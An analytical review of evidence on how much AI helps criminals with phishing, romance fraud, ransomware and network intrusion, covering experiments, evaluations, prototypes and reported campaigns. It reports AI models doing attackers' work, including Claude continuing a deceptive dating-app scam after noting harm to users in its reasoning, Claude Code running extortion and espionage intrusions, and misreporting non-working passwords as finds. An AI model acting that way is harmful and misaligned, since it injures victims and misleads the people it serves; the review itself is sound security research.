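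Heiding and colleagues expected a shared email to work less well on larger and more varied groups, where an attacker would have to write many versions. That expectation is reasonable, but their experiment did not test it. Their estimate of phishing's profitability also leaves out the time needed to turn a click into money, which they acknowledge probably makes the estimate too high in every scenario.

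### A test on 7,741 university staff

A much larger experiment did test a shared email on a varied group. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, worked with the Technical University of Braunschweig, which already sent its staff fake phishing emails as training. They started with only email addresses and found public information linked to 4,010 of the 7,741 employees. Models running on the researchers' own computers then wrote personalised emails to 3,310 of these people. A senior researcher wrote to another 100 by hand, spending five minutes on research and two on writing for each email. The remaining staff got one of two generic emails, either a password-reset message written by a human or a survey invitation written by GPT-4o.

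| Type of email | Heiding and colleagues, 101 recruits | Czybik and colleagues, 7,741 staff |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 12% | 4.1% (human), 3.7% (AI) |
| Written by human experts | 54%, one email for the group | 24.2%, personalised |
| Personalised by AI | 54% | 10.0% |
| Personalised by AI, with human corrections | 56% | Not tested |

In this test the human clearly beat the AI. The choice of models may partly explain the gap. Czybik and colleagues used open models that an attacker could run privately, and did not try to find the best possible system. They regard their result as a conservative lower bound. The university had warned staff a week earlier that phishing emails were coming, which probably reduced clicks, but it let the emails bypass its spam filter, which would have increased clicks.

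The AI emails were still much cheaper per click. They got 330 clicks on a budget of about $150. A person taking seven minutes per email, with a click rate of 24.2%, would need about 160 hours to get as many. Each AI email was less effective than one written by a skilled human, but AI gave the attacker uplift in scale by producing far more emails.

Personalisation probably helped less than Czybik and colleagues report. They found that it almost tripled the click rate, but most of the generic emails went to staff with no public information about them, who may differ from the others. They also sent generic emails to about 600 staff who did have public information, and an average of just under 6% clicked (3.3% to 7.6% across subgroups). Personalisation therefore less than doubled the rate among comparable people. More public information did not make the personalised emails more effective either,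 as the people with the most were the least likely to click on them.

Some researchers avoid live tests. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants rated harmless emails mixed with either AI-written spear-phishing emails or real ones, because sending the AI emails to their intended targets would have raised serious ethical concerns. Such ratings are further from actual fraud than clicks are, since people judging an email for a study are probably more alert than people clearing their inboxes.

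### From a campus experiment to an industry statistic

Microsoft (2025) brought the 2024 figures to a much wider audience in its annual *Digital Defense Report*. It describes growth in the scale and efficiency of attacks as the past year's most significant change in phishing, then states that AI-automated emails "achieved 54% click-through rates compared to 12% for standard attempts". The only reference to the experiment is an endnote 47 pages later, which is attached to a different sentence, about profits, and mentions only the 50-fold increase. Readers of the phishing page don't learn that the percentages came from 101 recruits, or that the "standard attempts" were a single email about a workshop.

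Readers of Microsoft's report have good reason to assume that its figures describe real attacks. *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025), the Microsoft post that launched the report, describes it as covering trends from July 2024 to June 2025.

Microsoft's infographic *AI's double-edged influence* (2025) is more misleading than the full report, which at least cites the source of the 54% figure, though obscurely. The infographic puts the figure beside statistics on fake account creation and ransomware incidents without naming the experiment. Its endnote attributes all data, unless otherwise stated, to Microsoft's own incident-response team, so the infographic presents a laboratory figure as a field measurement.

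News outlets and companies then repeated the figures as Microsoft's own. SC Media's *Higher phishing success, profitability seen with AI emails* attributed them to Microsoft's report, and a blog post by the email company Paubox, *Microsoft: AI makes phishing 4.5x more effective and far more profitable*, said the report had "measured" the 54%. PC Gamer's headline, *People are falling for AI phishing attempts 4.5x more often than human ones*, contradicts the experiment, in which the email by human experts did just as well as AI. The figures were by then being reported without this comparison, which is the one most relevant to uplift.

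### The AI Security Institute's fraud evaluation

The UK AI Security Institute's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime* covers whole frauds instead of single emails: romance scams, impersonation of a chief executive, and identity theft. In each scenario, the researchers played three kinds of criminal: a person without technical skills, a technically skilled person, and an organised group. They sent models a series of requests that followed the steps of the crime, because real criminals rarely get everything they need from one question.

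UK AISI ran more than 20,000 evaluations on 14 models and scored the responses with criteria developed with law-enforcement experts. On actionability, which measured whether a criminal could use the material directly, 88.5% of responses scored low. On information access, which measured whether the model gathered relevant information better than a basic web search would, 67.5% scored low. Most responses were refusals or general information. AISI concluded that current text models provide "limited operational uplift for fraud".

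Only 5% to 7% of responses looked ready to use or showed specialist insight. Almost all of these came from open-weight models, which anyone can download, after somebody had weakened or removed their safeguards. A model's safeguards mattered more than its size, its age or whether it could search the web.

The average across 14 models probably understates what a determined criminal could get, because criminals can choose the model that helps them most. If, for example, two of the 14 models had produced all of the most useful responses, and AISI had tested every model equally often, then 35% to 49% of those two models' responses would have been useful. The evaluation supports the narrower conclusion that models with working safeguards rarely help people who openly ask for help with fraud.

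Nobody tried the material on a victim, so even a useful response might not produce a successful fraud. AISI also tested only text, and warned that AI-generated images, audio and video might give different levels of uplift.

### A dating-app network with 4,700 AI personas

In April 2026, Anthropic found a fraud that closely resembled AISI's romance-scam scenario. A China-based studio had used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play many of the people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 AI personas talked with at least 25,000 people. The apps limited users' matches and messages and sold them coins to continue.

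Claude handled roughly 2.36 million messages in those two weeks, or up to 94 for each person reached. If the personas wrote all of them, doing the same work by hand would have taken about 350 people, each writing one message a minute for eight hours every day. The studio's systems also tracked which users had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot.

But the studio still needed people. AI had made conversation easy to produce, but convincing users that the profiles were real had become a bottleneck. The studio paid gig workers to help with this by making live video calls and following users on social media. The workers also exchanged messages, usually by tapping one of three replies suggested by a smaller model from another company. Users saw about three AI personas for every real person. If that ratio held across the network, the studio had recruited about 1,500 people, although many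 may have worked only occasionally.

### Why the tests missed this kind of uplift

The phishing experiments and AISI's evaluation scored individual emails or answers, but the dating-app studio gained from keeping thousands of conversations going at once. Its personas only had to be convincing enough to keep users talking and cost less than hiring people, which did not require them to be more persuasive than a human.

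AISI's actionability score was also unlikely to detect this gain. The studio had Claude chat with users rather than explain how to run a romance scam, and a friendly reply about somebody's weekend would look useless as criminal advice. Anthropic found that the studio's instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, and neither the payments nor the deception was visible from within a conversation. Claude stayed in character in effectively all of the exchanges Anthropic sampled. In a few, Claude noted the harm in its reasoning, including harm to users who had disclosed serious illness or acute distress, but continued. A model that refuses requests for help with fraud in an evaluation can therefore still do most of a fraudster's work.

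Spies have also gained from automating phishing tasks other than writing the message. Anthropic found a Russian-speaking espionage operator, probably linked to the state group Midnight Blizzard, who used AI to set up the websites and servers for phishing, send the emails and watch for successful break-ins. The operator stepped in mostly to refine the process. Experiments that compare click rates would miss this saved labor, because researchers normally set up the servers for both the human-written and the AI-written emails.

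Click rates can also overstate uplift. A filter may block an email that would have fooled a person, and defenders can use AI for filtering. In a test by Heiding and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97.25% of 363 phishing emails, most of them written by AI, and none of 18 legitimate emails. Eighteen emails are too few to establish a reliable false-alarm rate, which matters because companies must avoid blocking real mail. But an attacker facing such a filter would get a click rate far below the 54% in the experiment. Even successful clicks don't always lead to losses, because a bank may stop the payment or the victim may become suspicious.

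The dating-app case can't provide a precise estimate of uplift either. Anthropic selected it as a notable example rather than a typical one. The figure of 25,000 people includes users the personas talked to, whether or not they lost money, but it covers only two weeks. The case also doesn't show what the studio would have done without AI. The studio already had developers and a system for paying workers, so it might have run a smaller version with human staff. To estimate the uplift, an investigator would need the studio's accounts, particularly how much its users spent and how much it would have paid people to write the same 2.36 million messages.

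## Ransomware: the PromptLock prototype and the malware criminals made

After getting into a victim's network, through phishing or some other method, a ransomware gang has to find the files that matter, lock or steal them, and persuade the victim to pay. In August 2025, a security company announced that it had found ransomware that used a language model for these tasks, but the malware turned out to be a university prototype.

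### How a laboratory prototype was mistaken for real ransomware

The Slovak security company ESET announced on 27 August 2025 that it had discovered "the first AI-powered ransomware", which it named PromptLock (ESET, 2025). The program sent requests to a freely available language model, which wrote scripts to search the victim's files and then copy or encrypt them. Samples had appeared on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files to check them with many antivirus products.

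ESET called PromptLock a proof of concept, and there were signs that nobody was using it for crime. Its Bitcoin address reportedly belonged to Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's unidentified creator, so victims' payments would not have gone to the attacker. But ESET also called the threat "very real", and one of its researchers said AI had eliminated the need for teams of skilled developers.

Academics at New York University (NYU) then contacted ESET and pointed to their new paper, according to SecurityWeek's *PromptLock Only PoC, but AI-Powered Ransomware Is Real*. PromptLock was their prototype, which they called Ransomware 3.0.

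Even after the correction, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) listed PromptLock among five malware families with "novel AI capabilities" that the company had detected that year. Google labelled it experimental and a proof of concept, but did not mention that academics had built it. Google opens the report by warning that adversaries now use such malware in active operations, so readers could easily mistake PromptLock for a criminal's experiment.

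If an analyst checking prototypes against observed use counts PromptLock as an early sighting of AI ransomware, they are comparing the prototype with itself. An upload to VirusTotal is evidence that a program exists, but not that it reached a victim. The same caution applies to other samples that investigators can't attribute, because some may also come from researchers or hobbyists.

### How Ransomware 3.0 worked

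*Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that carries instructions in ordinary English instead of ready-made malicious code. On a victim's computer, the program sends these instructions to a language model one task at a time. The model writes code, the program runs it, and the model checks the result and tries again if the code failed. No human steps in after the program starts.

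The researchers tested two open-weight OpenAI models, with 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, on three stand-ins for victims: a personal computer, a company server and an industrial controller. Each held 200 to 500 files, including ten sensitive ones they had planted, such as tax returns and password lists. The table shows how often each step succeeded in ten runs per environment. A range means the rate differed between environments.

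| Phase | What the model had to do | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Gather basic facts about the computer | 100% | 90–100% |
| Reconnaissance | List the user's files | 100% | 100% |
| Leverage | Pick out the sensitive files | 90–100% | 70% |
| Leverage | Extract their contents | 10–40% | 90–100% |
| Launch | Decide whether to steal, encrypt or destroy them | 100% | 100% |
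| Launch | Steal files (personal computer) | 70% | 50% |
| Launch | Encrypt files (company server) | 90% | 80% |
| Launch | Destroy files (controller) | 100% | 90% |
| Notification | Write a ransom note | 100% | 100% |

Some of these rates overstate the prototype's performance. Raz and colleagues define success at picking out sensitive files as finding all ten, but they can't have scored it that way, because the larger model has a 100% success rate on the controller, where it found only 48% of the planted files. Across all three environments, the larger model found 69% of the files and the smaller model found 63%. The researchers argue that six or seven files out of ten may be enough to hurt a victim, which is reasonable, since a gang needs only a few files that the victim can't do without.

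The ransom notes were also less impressive than a perfect score suggests. The larger model often refused to extract the contents of sensitive files. In one run the researchers describe in detail, the attack continued after a refusal and encrypted nine of the ten files, but the note was not personalised because the program had no file contents to use.

The smaller model refused less often but made more mistakes. Its encryption code ran in eight of ten attempts and was correct in only one of those eight. An attacker could allow for most of the errors when decrypting, but in rare cases the files might be unrecoverable, which would hurt the attacker's income because victims pay to get their files back.

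The researchers also gave the model a lot of help. They fixed the order of the phases, wrote the instructions for every task and supplied an outline of the encryption routine. They included a ready-made way to upload stolen files in case the model's own code failed. The main decision left to the model was whether to steal, encrypt or destroy the files. It made the choice the researchers considered right for the computer in every run but one, in which the smaller model chose both theft and encryption.

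### What the 70 cents paid for

A full run used about 23,000 tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. Raz and colleagues estimated that this would cost $0.70 at the prices of GPT-5, a commercial OpenAI model. They did not run the attack on GPT-5 because they expected commercial providers to block such requests. They suggest the cost could fall to zero with an open model on the attacker's own hardware.

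The researchers compare this $0.70 with an average ransom payment of more than $2 million by 2025. Gangs had come to prefer large victims, and the researchers predict that automation will make smaller ones worth attacking too. But the $0.70 covers only the model's work on one computer the attacker has already broken into. The prototype did not break in, spread to other computers, avoid security software, negotiate or collect the money, and those steps could still need a lot of skilled labour.

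The researchers also didn't compare the prototype with existing ransomware. They note in their background section that gangs already lease finished ransomware to other criminals, and that one such gang, LockBit, was responsible for 44% of incidents worldwide in 2022. A criminal could therefore encrypt a victim's files without AI and without writing any code. To give uplift, the prototype would have to choose files better, write more effective ransom notes or be harder to detect than leased ransomware.

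Evading detection is the most interesting of these possibilities. The model wrote different code on every run, which makes the code harder for antivirus software to recognise, and the attack caused little unusual activity on a monitored test machine. But Raz and colleagues did not test the prototype against security products. Defenders can also look for the program that carries the instructions, and ESET already had a detection name for that program when it announced the discovery.

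### Malware that calls a model while it runs

Real attackers have also built malware that queries a model during an attack, mostly for tasks other than encryption. Google's November 2025 list contains three examples, not counting the PromptLock prototype or FRUITSHELL, which carries text meant to get past AI-based security tools but does not use a model itself. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) added HONESTCUE in February, and the next *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) examined PROMPTSPY, which ESET had found first, in May.

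| Malware | The model's job | Used on victims? | How well it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | Rewrite the malware to avoid antivirus software | No, experimental | Could not compromise a device |
| PROMPTSTEAL | Write commands that collect documents and system information | Yes, against Ukraine | Worked in live operations, but Google gives no figure for what it stole |
| QUIETVAULT | Search the victim's computer for more passwords and keys | Yes | Stole credentials, but the model's share is unknown |
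| HONESTCUE | Write code that downloads and starts other malware | Probably still a proof of concept | Ran the model's code in memory, but Google linked it to no known attacker |
| PROMPTSPY | Operate an Android phone by reading its screen | Google reported no victims | Could tap and swipe without a human operator |

PROMPTSTEAL is the clearest case of real use. APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, used it against Ukraine, and Google called this the first time it had seen malware query a language model in a live operation. The malware got commands from the model for the same few routine jobs each time, and a programmer could have written those commands into it. Google doesn't say whether the model helped APT28 avoid detection. The technique worked, but there is no evidence that APT28 achieved more with it than it would have with ordinary malware.

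PROMPTFLUX had a more ambitious design. In one version, Google's model Gemini was meant to rewrite the whole program every hour. But its author had left some features unfinished, and the self-rewriting function was switched off in the samples Google examined. HONESTCUE was more developed, though it used Gemini for another routine job. All its samples came from a single VirusTotal account, so Google suspected that one person or a small group was testing an idea. In February, Google concluded that it had seen no "revolutionary paradigm shifts" from experiments of this kind.

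Using a model makes more sense for PROMPTSPY, a backdoor (a program that gives an attacker hidden control of a device). It sends Gemini a description of the phone's screen and receives taps and swipes to carry out. A programmer would struggle to write these movements in advance because screens vary between phones and apps. Google notes that earlier Android backdoors relied heavily on people. Google found no apps containing PROMPTSPY on its Play store.

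Three of the five programs used Gemini, probably reflecting both attackers' preferences and Google's ability to see how its own model is used. If malware queries a model on the attacker's own server, as Ransomware 3.0 did, security companies would have to find it on victims' computers.

Analysts can also overcount malware that uses AI. Decipher's *Google* (2025) describes SesameOp, a backdoor that Microsoft researchers found in a real incident. It connected to an OpenAI service only to collect commands that its operators had left there.

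### Why attackers usually generate code in advance

Malware that depends on a model has weaknesses that ordinary malware does not. The victim's computer must be able to reach the model, and the company that runs the model can cut off access, as Google did with PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSPY.

Code that a model writes during an attack is also more likely to fail than code tested beforehand. In the NYU tests, the smaller model produced correct encryption in one run out of ten. At that rate, a criminal preparing in advance would need ten attempts on average to get a correct program, and could then use it on every victim. If the model instead wrote new code during each attack, the encryption would be correct for only one victim in ten. A better model narrows this gap, but testing the code first is still safer.

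Attackers can keep changing their malware without having it contact a model. Anthropic found that the Russian-speaking espionage operator who automated phishing also had AI agents check whether security products were detecting the malware. When it was detected, the agents rebuilt it until the products no longer detected it, then prepared it for use again.

Google's May report contains a cruder example. Suspected Russian attackers used two malware families, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, against Ukrainian organisations after having a model pad the code with harmless filler to hide its purpose. LONGSTREAM's filler included 32 checks of the computer's daylight saving setting. In CANFAIL, the model left comments marking the filler as unused, which made it easier to recognise.

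### AI-assisted extortion and ransomware for sale

In the same month that ESET announced PromptLock, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) described a criminal who had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for extortion. The campaign potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies.

Claude Code scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses, then helped the criminal steal credentials, move through networks and disguise malware. It also sorted the stolen data, used victims' financial records to work out how much to demand, and wrote ransom notes tailored to each victim. The demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000.

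The criminal threatened to publish the stolen data but did not encrypt anything. SecurityWeek overlooked encryption when it wrote that Claude Code had performed all the activities Ransomware 3.0 was designed for. Like the prototype, the campaign used AI to find valuable data and write personalised threats.

Anthropic assesses that AI let one person have the impact of an entire criminal team. That is plausible given the number of targets, but Anthropic doesn't report how many victims paid or what that person had managed before using AI, so we can't tell how much of the campaign was uplift.

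Anthropic's report also covers a seller in the United Kingdom who did offer ransomware and had advertised on criminal forums since at least January 2025. The seller apparently couldn't write encryption or fix technical problems without Claude, yet Anthropic's analysts judged the malware capable. This is stronger evidence of uplift to a novice than anything in the NYU tests, where experts built and ran the attack. Anthropic doesn't give the number of buyers or victims, so the case is weaker evidence of harm than of uplift.

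The seller charged the most, $1,200, for a tool that hides programs from antivirus software. The ransomware itself cost $400, and a kit with a control panel cost $800. These are asking prices from one seller, but they fit the idea that encryption was already easy and that avoiding detection, which the NYU prototype left out, was harder.

Anthropic also found a more skilled user, a Russian-speaking developer who knew the inner workings of Windows well but relied heavily on Claude to write malware. Samples appeared on VirusTotal within two hours of Claude generating the code. For someone like this, the uplift is probably mostly speed.

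### Where in the attack AI mattered most

Raz and colleagues correctly expected AI to help extortionists by searching a victim's files for valuable material and writing threats based on it. They may also have been right that automation would make smaller victims worth attacking. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion in September 2026, arguing that AI lowers the cost of each attack while leaving the possible payoff much the same. But this is the company's interpretation of its cases, and nobody has measured whether the typical victim has become smaller.

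The prototype was less useful as a guide to where AI would help criminals most. It concentrated on what happens after the break-in, and its most novel feature was having the model write the malicious code on the victim's computer. But criminals could already lease software for encrypting files. In the campaign against 17 organisations, AI also did much of the work that had to be done before the prototype could run, such as finding a way in and moving through the network. In the later ShinyHunters cases, criminals also used AI to speed up break-ins and data theft, and in one case they put more than a terabyte of a technology company's data on a public website to force it to pay.

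The NYU researchers were open about what they had left out, and testing a break-in on a real company would have been irresponsible. But some of their claims go beyond what they tested, such as the claim that people with no experience of making malware could launch a complete ransomware campaign. Such a campaign depends on steps the experiment did not cover, and the uplift on those steps could be larger or smaller than the prototype's results suggest.

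Attacks closer to the prototype have since appeared. In July 2026, *AI agent ran a full ransomware attack solo, Sysdig says* (Constantin, 2026) reported on JadePuffer, billed as the first ransomware attack that an AI agent planned and executed from end to end. In November, the security company Bitdefender described an attack on European schools in which a human operator and an AI agent shared the work (Baciu, *3AM Hits European Schools*). According to *Experts warn of the first documented case of 'agentic ransomware'* (Cawley, 2026), JadePuffer lost the data it encrypted, so the victim probably could not have recovered it by paying. The NYU tests had hinted at this problem.

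## Network intrusion: autonomous agents, a controlled trial and real campaigns

The NYU ransomware prototype started on a computer that the attacker had already broken into. In a real attack, intruders often have to break into one machine on a company's network and then move from there to the machines that hold something valuable. This second step, called lateral movement, takes judgement because intruders can see only part of the network at a time.

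### Incalmo and the Equifax replay

Companies pay "red teams" of specialists to break into their networks and report the weaknesses. Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025), in *Incalmo*, tested whether a language model could do this work by itself. The researchers, from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, built 40 simulated company networks of 22 to 50 computers each. The networks had known flaws, such as unpatched software and passwords stored in plain text, but no defenders. In ten networks, the attacker had to steal data, and in the other 30 it had to take full control of key machines.

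One network imitated that of Equifax, an American credit-reporting company. In 2017, intruders got into two Equifax web servers through a flaw that had been public for two months, found passwords on one of them, and took personal data from 48 databases. The researchers' system, also called Incalmo, used Claude Sonnet 4 as its planner. It broke into one web server but could get no further from there, so it tried the other one, found the passwords and copied data from all 48 databases in 54 minutes.

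Incalmo obtained at least one valuable file or machine in 37 of the 40 networks. Successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15 in model fees. Singer and colleagues used a generous standard, counting a network as a success if any of five attempts reached any of its targets. All five attempts succeeded in 28 networks. Even with the five attempts combined, Incalmo reached every target in only nine networks.

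### How much depended on the scaffolding

The best earlier system, which let the same model write its own commands, succeeded in 3 of the 40 networks. When the researchers studied its failures with several models, they found that 47% to 90% of its actions were irrelevant to the attack. It also got the commands wrong in 6% to 41% of the relevant tasks.

In Incalmo, the model chooses among five kinds of task rather than writing commands: scanning the network, moving to another machine, gaining more privileges, searching a machine and copying data out. Ordinary programs written by the researchers carry out the task, using a library of existing exploits (programs that take advantage of known flaws). Other programs record what the attack has found and work out which machines it could reach next. Singer and colleagues removed these parts in turn to see which ones mattered.

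| Version of Incalmo | Networks where it succeeded |
|---|---|
| Complete, with ten different models | 6 to 9 of 10, depending on the model |
| The model can't consult the records or the route-finding program | 1 to 5 fewer, depending on the model |
| The model gets 19 smaller actions instead of the five tasks | 0 of 10 with every model |
| The model carries out all five tasks itself (Claude Sonnet 3.5) | 0 of 3 |

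The choice of model mattered much less than the scaffolding. Small models such as Claude Haiku 3.5 succeeded in most networks with the full scaffolding, while larger models using the earlier system mostly failed.

Incalmo's success therefore owes much to its programmers. Singer and colleagues also tried Caldera, an established attack tool with more than 1,000 built-in actions and no language model, and it made little progress. Comparison with a tool that has no language model is the right kind for measuring uplift, but Caldera also lacked Incalmo's task programs and route-finding. They did not test a simple rule-based planner with those parts, which might have done well too, in which case the language model would have added little.

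Newer models seem to need less help. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that the original tests used a standard agent with ordinary security tools. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a version of Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted Anthropic model, finished the exercise in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview also completed a second exercise that no model had finished before. These networks were small and undefended, and the agent started with access to them.

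Scaffolding still affects scores. On *Cyber Model Arena*, a benchmark of general security tasks from the security company Wiz, Claude Sonnet 5 scores 42% with one set of tools and 59.3% with another.

### The RAND trial

Incalmo and the AISI exercises had no human attackers, so they can't show how much AI adds to what a person can do. AISI commissioned RAND to measure this among people less skilled than expert hackers.

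Aguirre and colleagues recruited 157 people, some novices and some with technical backgrounds, and randomly gave half access to AI. The models were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all used as chatbots. Participants had eight hours to work on three attack chains, which covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws.

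Almost no participants finished the harder chains. On the easiest one, novices gained 18 percentage points and technical participants gained 5, but most of the trial's estimates were not statistically significant.

The trial could still have missed a substantial gain from AI. If the participants divided evenly between the two skill levels, each comparison was between about 39 people with AI and 39 without. In groups that small, chance alone can easily produce a difference of nearly 20 percentage points. The harder chains were even less informative because almost everybody failed them, so the results couldn't distinguish useless help from help that fell just short.

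The novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, and think AI gave novices some mix of basic skills and the motivation to continue. If the same is true outside the laboratory, AI may increase the number of people who attempt attacks more than it improves their chances at the difficult steps.

Refusals reduced the help participants got from AI. Half of those with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of that group needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured uplift from models with working safeguards. A criminal could avoid these delays by using a model without safeguards, though it might be less capable.

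### A smaller trial with easier tasks

Che, Poveda and colleagues did detect a gain among novices in *Script Kiddie Uplift*. "Script kiddie" is hackers' slang for someone who runs attack programs they couldn't have written. The researchers designed eight tasks that such a person might realistically try, divided each into steps, and had experts check that the steps were feasible. 38 novices made 101 attempts, using either code written by mid-2025 models or only the internet.

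Participants with the code got 0.88 steps further on average (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71) and did better in seven of the eight tasks. A second analysis, which estimated the effect separately for each task and then combined the results, was less conclusive. In that analysis, a randomly chosen participant with the code had an estimated 59% chance of outperforming one without it (confidence interval 46% to 72%), where 50% would mean no difference.

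Counting steps makes a trial more sensitive than counting completed attacks, because getting stuck at step four instead of step three still counts as a gain. But an attacker who gets stuck at step four usually has no victim. The results of the RAND trial and this one are therefore compatible. AI in 2025 seems to have helped novices get further through an attack, but not often to complete it.

Weaker participants benefited most. Among people who worked under both conditions, those below the 60th percentile closed 47% of the gap to the top performers. Some of that improvement may be regression to the mean. If Che and colleagues ranked people by how they did without the code, the bottom group would include some who had a bad attempt and would have improved anyway.

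### Real intrusions by agents

In mid-September 2025, the month the RAND trial began, Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code to break into organisations in several countries. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and succeeded against a handful.

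Anthropic estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, though some security researchers have questioned the evidence. Human operators chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the operator spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the results. In another, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting and sorting data, and the operator spent 5 to 20 minutes. At those rates, one person could in principle supervise about 20 jobs at once.

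The group's framework resembled Incalmo in connecting a model to existing open-source tools and keeping records so that an attack could resume after a break. But the group succeeded against only a handful of 30 targets, a far lower rate than Incalmo's 37 out of 40. Real organisations have defenders, and these targets were not guaranteed to have a way in. Claude also sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its output.

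AI's clearest benefit to the campaign was saving labour, but the uplift is hard to estimate because a state-sponsored group could presumably break into organisations before it had AI.

Anthropic found more such operations in 2026. GTG-20006, the Russian-speaking espionage operator who automated phishing and malware repair, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. AI carried out parts of the intrusions directly, including lateral movement, and helped extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. The operator took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government technology authority.

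GTG-50014 is Anthropic's name for suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it unless paid. One of them broke into a software provider and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same affiliate also copied login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In many of these intrusions, the operators may not have understood the systems they were in, because they gave the AI a general goal and left the details to it.

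Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* reports that Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed a similar, nearly autonomous attack in July 2026. Agents mapped 21 connected government systems, compromised 85 accounts and took more than 2,564 personnel records in about four days.

According to CyberInsider, Google reported in September that a criminal had used several AI agents to build and launch a large credential-theft operation in under six hours. The operation stole thousands of passwords and access keys. Google's researchers thought the agents' speed and independence mattered more than the techniques, which were not new. They also reported that a China-linked espionage group had tried and failed to build an agent for exploring targets. Published accounts of misuse seldom include such failures.

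Google went further in November, writing that attackers were increasingly deploying autonomous multi-agent frameworks and calling this a "significant threshold". A companion post, *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026), was blunter. Autonomy measures how much work attackers hand over to AI, but not how many more organisations they break into as a result.

### What 832 banned accounts were doing

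These campaigns are unusual. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers a broader set of cases, drawn from 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It includes only accounts with enough detail to classify, so even this set is not a random sample of misuse.

Most of the accounts used Claude to prepare attacks. Some 69% used it to develop tools, nearly always malware, and 65% used it to disguise files or code. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement, an ability Incalmo demonstrated. Some of the other account holders may have used a different AI tool for this step or done it themselves, and others may never have got into a network.

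Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score out of 100. The share scoring medium or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Over the same period, the accounts were used more for tasks that imply the attacker is already inside a network, such as listing user accounts, and less for building tools.

The rise in scores does not directly measure uplift, because up to 35 of the 100 points depend on the user's apparent intent, skill, efforts to avoid detection and other signs of threat. An account can therefore score highly even if Claude added little. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may also explain part of the increase.

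### Chatbots, agents and newer models

AI gave the trial participants little measurable help, while hackers were using it to break into government networks. In RAND's follow-up, Sperisen and colleagues gave the trial's challenges to an AI agent, and the results make this contrast even harder to interpret.

| | RAND trial | RAND follow-up | GTG-1002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who did the work | People, half of them with chatbots | Claude Code, with minimal supervision | Claude Code, supervised by state-sponsored hackers |
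| Models | Leading models of August 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Claude models available by September 2025 |
| Time | Eight hours | Under an hour per challenge | Several days or more |
| Targets | Fixed challenges | The same challenges | About 30 organisations that the hackers chose |
| Result | Hardly anyone finished the harder chains | The agent solved every challenge | A handful of successful intrusions |

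A plausible reason GTG-1002 succeeded where the trial participants mostly failed is that it used an agent. Both used models from the same period, so the age of the models can't explain the difference. Incalmo shows how much the software around a model can matter, since improving it raised the number of successful attacks from 3 to 37 with the same model. But both systems in that comparison were agents, so the result doesn't measure the advantage of an agent over a chatbot. GTG-1002's operators were also more skilled than the trial's participants, which may also explain part of the difference.

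The follow-up doesn't resolve this either, because it replaced chatbots with an agent, used newer models and removed the human participants all at once. Some of its times and costs may also be too low, because one model used progress that another had left on the target. To separate the effects of these changes, researchers could run the 2025 models in Claude Code on the same challenges, and give new participants 2026 models as chatbots. If the older models solved the challenges as agents, the RAND trial's results would be better evidence about chatbots than about the AI of its time.

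Newer models probably contributed to the follow-up's success. AISI tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time human experts need for them. In February 2026, it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, it would have roughly tripled between August 2025 and April 2026. We can't tell from this whether tripling would be enough to turn near-universal failure into complete success.

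Guru and colleagues found that an account's risk score didn't depend on whether the user had a chatbot or an agent. This is weak evidence that agents don't matter. About 80% of the accounts used Claude Code, which leaves few for comparison. The scoring system also gives extra points for agentic tools, so equal totals are hard to interpret. Because the sample consists of banned accounts, it may also miss people who gave up because a chatbot helped them so little.

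### Time and skill

Eight hours is not long for a novice to learn hacking, and real attackers can take weeks. More time might have let the trial's AI group finish the harder chains, but it would also have let the control group learn more from ordinary sources, so the difference between them could have grown or shrunk. Neither trial reported results for different time limits, so we don't know which.

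An agent is more likely to run short of tokens than time, because researchers normally cap how many tokens it may use. Time was evidently not the obstacle for the agent in RAND's follow-up. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens in its network exercises and concluded that performance would probably keep improving beyond that. An attacker willing to use more tokens could therefore do better than the agents did in these tests.

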